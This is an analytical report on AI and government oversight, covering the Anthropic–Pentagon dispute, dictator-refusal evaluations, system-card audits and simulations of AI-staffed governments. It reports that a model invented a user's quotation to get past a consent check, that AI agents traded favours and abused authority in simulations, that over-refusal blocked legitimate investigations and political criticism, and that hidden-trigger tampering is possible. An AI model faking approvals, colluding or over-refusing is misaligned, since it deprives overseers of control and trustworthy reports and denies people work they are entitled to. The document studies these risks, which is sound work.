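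In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

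### A restraint on the state, or a private veto

Anthropic's defenders can argue that it restrained the state where the law did not. Klein says that an "any lawful use" term would in practice mean whatever Hegseth says, because the meaning of the law is often in dispute and outsiders rarely learn what a defence agency is doing. He wants Congress to write the rules. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, told him that Congress had not done its job and that many of her colleagues feared the political money tied to AI. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few restraints left on the state.

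Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said such decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Klein concedes that elected officials are more accountable to the public than the heads of AI companies. Citizens cannot vote out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, or summon him to explain why he prohibits one use and not another. Another company might refuse to let its model help enforce a tax or environmental law.

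How far Anthropic claimed a veto depends partly on disputed facts. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. If so, a company executive could have had to decide during an operation whether it could go ahead with Claude, which would come close to a veto. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic was not preventing the government from acting unless no other supplier could do the work.

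The courts also described Anthropic's technical control differently. Lin found that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that its two restrictions existed only in the contract. The Washington majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a future weapons system might fail when soldiers needed it.

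Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic cannot change the old model but does train its replacement. The department tests each replacement before using it, but experiments with hidden triggers suggest such tests can miss deliberate tampering. The government conceded, though, that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The same fear could therefore justify excluding any supplier the government distrusts. Klein asks whether a Democratic president elected in 2028 would be right to ban Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, because Musk openly pursues his own political goals.

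This dispute suggests that suppliers are a weak check on a government, because one company's refusal only delays it until another company agrees. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and the department made deals with OpenAI and xAI. The case doesn't test AI as an independent authority, since Claude itself decided nothing.

The dispute also affects branch-controlled AI, because Congress and the courts need suppliers that do not fear the president. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns. After seeing this, other companies might hesitate to help a congressional committee audit the president's systems. Lin's ruling offers suppliers some protection, but Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling leaves companies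 open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

### Several suppliers, open models and public systems

A branch that buys from several suppliers can keep working if one of them fails, raises its prices or falls out with the president. After the February announcements, one of Anthropic's partners switched a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. But switching can be slow where security matters. The Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and had earlier taken 18 months to vet Anthropic for classified work. A legislature would have to vet a second supplier before needing it, and train staff on both systems. The second model might also make many of the same mistakes as the first.

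Having more AI suppliers to choose from also helps the executive, because each supplier is less able to restrain a president who can turn to another. A country that wants to limit surveillance therefore needs a statute that binds every supplier and every agency.

Schneier and Sanders would let individual judges choose their own AI tools, but worry that one company's product could become dominant throughout the courts. Letting each judge choose would make it harder to influence many rulings through one model. But a court's technical staff would find it harder to test every tool, and two people with similar cases might get different results because their judges used different software. A short list of approved products from separate companies seems a reasonable compromise.

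An open-weight model gives a branch more control. Once the branch downloads a copy, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the branch's own engineers can inspect the weights, retrain the model and keep every prompt on their own machines. Anthropic cannot withdraw deployed copies of Claude Gov either, but the department still depends on the company for the next version and for permission to use it.

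The main cost is staff. Suppose a legislature bought two large servers for $400,000 each and employed six engineers at $250,000 a year. It would spend $2.3 million in the first year, less than half a percent of GAO's annual budget of roughly $800 million. These figures are illustrative, and a service for every office would cost far more. The model would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones. That may not matter for comparing payments with appropriations, but it could matter a great deal for finding a flaw in the executive's latest system. A downloaded model would also keep any secret loyalty that someone had trained into it.

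Governments can also pay to train a model themselves. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer. They published its data sources and methods along with its weights, so auditors can examine much more than commercial suppliers usually disclose. Few legislatures could afford such a project alone, and a publicly funded model is likely to be less capable than the leading companies' products.

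Public ownership also doesn't determine which branch controls an AI tool. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to models from several companies. On 27 February 2026, after Trump's announcement, GSA told agencies it was immediately suspending every Anthropic model on the platform. If congressional committees had relied on USAi, they would have lost those models the same day, without a vote in either chamber. Congress would be safer running its own copy of a public model, on computers it pays for and with staff only Congress can dismiss.

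## Experiments and surveys on AI models, officials and citizens

A legislature that runs its own copy of a model decides who can switch it off, but it still needs to know how the model responds to unlawful requests and whether staff would notice the model's mistakes. Researchers have begun to test both, and pollsters have asked citizens how much power AI should have. None of these studies compares AI controlled by a branch with an independent AI authority in a working government, so the evidence on each design is indirect.

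### Whether AI models refuse to help a would-be dictator

In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political economist Andy Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments. They include building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation and hiding safety problems from inspectors. The imagined culprits are officials in some scenarios and AI companies in others. Hall wrote the requests at six levels of difficulty. AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, rotating as judges so that none graded itself. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the model refused the request or meaningfully resisted its harmful part.

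Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. The models generally resisted less when the purpose was less explicit, and at the hardest level all five complied almost every time.

Models with perfect scores might still comply with some requests. If Hall divided his scenarios evenly, each level had 23 of them. A model that resists all 23 could still comply with as many as 12 percent of similar requests, by the usual 95 percent standard. An official who wanted help with a purge could also ask more than once.

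Hall had not yet checked the AI judges against human raters or submitted the work for peer review. He also tested the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an organisation gives a model before anyone uses it. A government would normally write one, which could make a model more careful or more obedient.

Later results for newer models are hard to rely on. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a commentary, copied scores from the test's public leaderboard on 20 July 2026, when the leaderboard covered 20 models and 103 scenarios that Hall had withheld from publication. Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 91.3 percent resistance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.4 percent, Grok 4.5 scored 66 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 11.7 percent. However, the commentary gives Llama 4 Maverick 0 percent overall and 100 percent on direct requests, which cannot both be right.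 Its figures suggest little more than that large differences between companies persisted into the summer.

The commentary also makes a doubtful inference when it treats a 91 percent score as evidence that Claude Fable 5 refuses too much useful work. The scenarios are all supposed to be authoritarian, so a high score shows only that the model resisted requests it was meant to resist. Testing whether it also turns away honest civil servants would require giving it ordinary government tasks that resemble the authoritarian ones.

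Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) added a related measure called "undermining liberal democracy", which covers help with coups, election tampering and politically motivated surveillance or censorship. A footnote credits Hall's test as the inspiration. Hall went further in his newsletter, Free Systems, writing that Anthropic was using his test both to train and to evaluate its models. If he is right about the training, a better score could mean only that the model has learned these particular scenarios. Hall therefore wants to add new ones and keep them secret.

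Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes the method in more detail. An investigator model runs about 4,100 simulated sessions from some 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scores every session on every measure, even measures irrelevant to the session. The average score for undermining democracy therefore includes many sessions that have nothing to do with politics. Readers can use it to compare models, but not to estimate how often a model would help with a coup.

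In the September findings, the new model was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authority that it could not verify. A president's aide who asks an AI system for something improper will often say that the lawyers have approved it, so a model that believes such claims gives little protection against such requests.

Branch-controlled AI depends on human approval, which a model can fabricate. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model invented a quotation from the user to satisfy software that required the user's explicit consent before a destructive operation. Anthropic found such circumventions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the exchanges it monitored, and says they aimed at finishing the user's task. But even a rate of 0.005 percent would mean 50 cases per million exchanges. A budget office that wants a person to approve each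 payment should collect the approval through a channel the model cannot write to.

Anthropic's models did both the investigating and the judging in this audit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. An older model judged this audit, so that finding does not show that the scores are wrong, but a government should want someone outside Anthropic to repeat the test. Anthropic lists other gaps in the audit, including very long tasks, work among several AI agents and conversations in languages other than English. A ministry in Tirana or Seoul would probably use its AI in all three ways.

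### When refusal protects the wrong people

A model that refuses improper requests from a government may also refuse proper requests from people who want to restrain that government. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found in *Blind Refusal* that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help users get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or an illegitimate authority imposed them. Such a model would be of little use to citizens who wanted to get around a ruler's decree banning the opposition.

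The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found a similar problem with political speech. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), it asked ten commercial models for material criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech environments and 34 percent about restrictive ones. The testers used an Australian internet address and the models ran mostly on computers in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not bind the testers. The result does not establish why the models refused, but it means that the rulers who most need criticism get some protection from it.

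Investigators can run into the same obstacle. According to Live in the Future, Hugging Face tried to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead. A congressional auditor examining an illegal surveillance program would also have to show an AI system material it has learned to reject. A model that is good at refusing a corrupt president's requests may therefore be poor at helping to investigate that president, and the auditor's office should test for this before an emergency.

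Hall gives the case for and against models refusing government requests. As models do more of a government's work, those without good values become tools for anyone who controls them. But a request to moderate online content could be part of ordinary administration or of a system of censorship, and a model often cannot distinguish the two. A company that trains its model to refuse both has overruled an elected government. Hall wants models to get better at recognising what they are helping to build, and he would let laws, contracts and democratic bodies decide what should follow. Forethought's automatic alerts to an oversight body would suit this approach, though in some cases the harm would be done before anyone read them.

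### Governments staffed by AI agents

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) simulated whole governments, with AI agents playing institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. Each agent had its own goals, powers and limits. A coordinating program passed messages between them, worked out the results of their actions and stopped any agent from forcing another to act. A separate AI judge then checked the transcripts for abuses.

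The researchers compared three simplified templates for arranging authority, which they labelled communist, socialist and US federal. The templates do not describe real countries. They differ in how much power the executive holds, how oversight works and who coordinates the economy. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one case of what the researchers call core corruption, meaning direct abuse of authority or an exchange of favours.

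| Model playing the institutions | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 100% | 80% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that behave corruptly almost everywhere. They credit the lower rates under the socialist template to its shared authority and collective oversight.

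The results for Claude and GPT-5 mini suggest that structure can matter a great deal, but judging by the percentages, each combination had only about 8 to 12 runs. If Claude's 60 percent comes from six runs out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The exception is also large, because it excludes the cases where the model mattered most. The researchers attribute those cases to greater capability, but training seems a more likely explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and was much less corrupt.

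The last column is also not evidence against the separation of powers. The federal template changed several features at once, so it is unclear which of them led Claude to misbehave. And each condition pairs one model with one structure, so the institutions in a run were checking close copies of themselves, whereas real branches contain different people.

Light safeguards, such as written charters placed in the agents' memory, reduced abuses in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe ones.

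Madison thought every check on power needed a motive, and a simulation can give an AI something like one by paying it a salary. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), AI agents worked in a hierarchy under a manager. When the manager's role came with pay, five of the six models traded private favours. Claude had already done so without pay, making 20 deals per 100 agent-rounds (one agent acting in one round), and this rose to 23.8 with pay. GPT-4o made no deals in either case. The models could not spend the pay outside the game, so they were presumably acting out what people do in such roles. An AI authority might do the same if its instructions described it as an ambitious official, and a test without that description would not reveal the problem. According to the study, outsiders often cannot tell a corrupt deal from the ordinary bargaining that leaders have to do.

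*PAVE* (2026), a study of rule-breaking among AI agents, summarises an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 agents shared a limited resource. Groups that elected a leader lasted longer and did better than groups without one. In another experiment, agents could choose between an institution that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o agents chose the one with punishment and cooperated, while models trained for reasoning chose the one without it and exploited it. If reasoning models generally do this, a more capable AI system might be worse at accepting limits on itself, but one choice in one game is weak evidence for that.

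These simulations leave out most of what makes a check work, since no human judge can overturn an agent's decision, no reporter questions the treasury, and nobody can lose an election. The studies also do not compare an AI that advises with one that decides, because AIs hold every office. They can reveal weaknesses that designers should look for, but a model that behaves well in a simulation may behave differently when real money is at stake. Hall himself points out that the refusal tests are also limited, because a powerful official or the head of an AI company can always get around a model's safeguards, for example by changing the model, and no test of the public version would detect that.

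### Whether officials correct bad advice

Branch-controlled AI depends on the people it advises being able to tell good advice from bad. Psychologists have long worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this bias, acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. The report says that the size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether users have to answer for the result. Overlooking a problem is the worse error for a watchdog, because nobody will question a missing alert, whereas an agency will complain about a false one.

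The best-known experiments on officials are by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, circulated in 2021 as *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* and published in final form in 2023. They ran three studies in the Netherlands with hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about a teacher along with information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This is evidence against special deference to algorithms, but people might still defer too much to both.

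The second study, with 904 people, also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it otherwise. Participants did this with advice from both sources. The third study repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were unusually alert because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently shown how an algorithm could help officials treat families unfairly. That is plausible, but they had no pre-scandal results for civil servants to compare with.

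Selective adherence could be a serious problem in spending disputes, driven by party loyalty instead of ethnic stereotypes. A committee chair might accept an alert about a president from the other party and dismiss the same alert about a president from her own. Researchers could test legislative staff for this the same way they would test an AI authority, by changing only the president's party.

Newer work suggests that people also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0 percent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' training or experience seems to have made them less likely to follow incorrect advice, but no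 more likely to accept correct advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why both mistakes matter. Suppose an AI auditor reviews 1,000 holds on spending, of which 50 are unlawful. It flags 45 of the unlawful holds and wrongly flags 20 lawful ones. Officials then reject 9 of the 45 correct alerts and 15 of the 20 false ones.

| Outcome | Officials decide after an alert | The AI's alerts bind |
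|---|---|---|
| Unlawful holds that survive | 14 | 5 |
| Lawful holds wrongly blocked | 5 | 20 |

In the first column, the software flagged nine of the 14 surviving violations, but officials dismissed the alerts. An independent AI authority would stop those nine, but it would also block 15 more lawful decisions. Which result is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how easily someone can reverse it. Better software would improve both columns, while training officials would improve only the first. The training would have to make officials better at judging alerts, because if they just became more suspicious, they would also reject more correct alerts.

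*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance in the United States, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its own answers were accurate. The best way to divide the work between people and software remains unclear. Answering factual questions about benefits is reasonably comparable to much of an auditor's work, but answering them does not show whether a caseworker would stand up to a superior.

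Trials inside working agencies can avoid the artificiality of an online survey. *Better Together?* (2025) describes one in child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and staff saw an algorithm's risk scores only for children in one of them. The procedure was otherwise nearly the same. Random assignment lets researchers measure how the scores change both staff decisions and what happens to the children afterwards.

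A legislature could evaluate its own auditing software in the same way. For a year, analysts would review some accounts with AI alerts and similar accounts without them, and the legislature would compare the violations found. It could also insert violations from past cases into the analysts' files without alerts, to test whether they still noticed problems. If they found fewer of these over time, the legislature would know that its human check was becoming a formality.

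The existing experiments cannot settle how officials would behave under pressure. Cadets and members of the public lack the experience of someone who has worked in a budget office for ten years, and none of these studies gave judges or legislators the same test. A hypothetical decision about a teacher carries no risk to the participant's career. An official may believe an alert about the president and still do nothing, yet would score as a success in an experiment that measures only whether people recognise good advice.

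### What citizens accept, and what they consider legitimate

People often welcome AI that looks for wrongdoing but object to AI that governs. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, conducted in June 2025. About 70 percent wanted AI to play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits, but a majority wanted it to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. An AI authority over spending would fall between these two activities, since it would search for violations and then act on what it found.

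Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. *European Tech Insights* (2021), from IE University in Spain, reports a survey that asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving their seats to an algorithm. About 51 percent of European respondents were in favour, including 66 percent of Spaniards, while 69 percent of British respondents were opposed. The question combined two proposals, and someone who merely disliked politicians might have said yes to both. The national samples averaged only about 250 people, and the survey took place before most of the public had used a chatbot.

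Accepting a system is also different from believing it is legitimate. A driver may accept a parking algorithm because it is quick, without thinking it has any right to govern. Legitimacy matters most to the people a decision goes against. If an AI authority released money that a president wanted to withhold, the president's supporters would need a reason to respect a decision they disliked.

In an experiment by Starke and Lünich, *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), 572 participants considered EU decisions made by politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. They rated how far citizens could take part, how good the process was and how good the results were. Politicians alone scored best for participation. On process and results, participants saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI, but they tended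 to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

This is some support for branch-controlled AI, because adding software did not make the politicians' process or results seem less legitimate. It is weaker evidence about an independent AI authority with a narrow job, because people who would not let AI write the EU's budget might still let it stop ministers from breaking the budget parliament had passed. The experiment also did not include an AI decision that a human body could override.

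*Citizens' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Public Services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a British choice experiment in which people compared hypothetical systems for handling visas and parking permits. More human involvement usually increased acceptance, although for parking permits people preferred to limit officials' discretion. Accuracy, transparency, a right of appeal and keeping private companies out also increased acceptance. But human involvement did little to make up for poor accuracy or the sharing of personal data. Respondents therefore seem to have wanted a system that worked and that they could challenge.

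A similar experiment could present the two designs. Respondents would choose between AI that only publishes its findings, AI that blocks a president until Congress votes, and AI that nobody can override. The descriptions would also vary in who could retrain the system. Researchers could tell some respondents that the system had just ruled against a president they supported, and others that it had ruled against one they opposed. If approval depended mainly on who had lost, a legislature could infer very little from support in an ordinary opinion poll about whether the AI authority would survive its first major decision.

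Even a well-designed survey measures opinions about a description of an AI authority, since most respondents have never lived under one. They may change their minds after its first expensive mistake or its first success against corruption. A majority in a poll also cannot replace the public debate and the statute that would authorise such a system.
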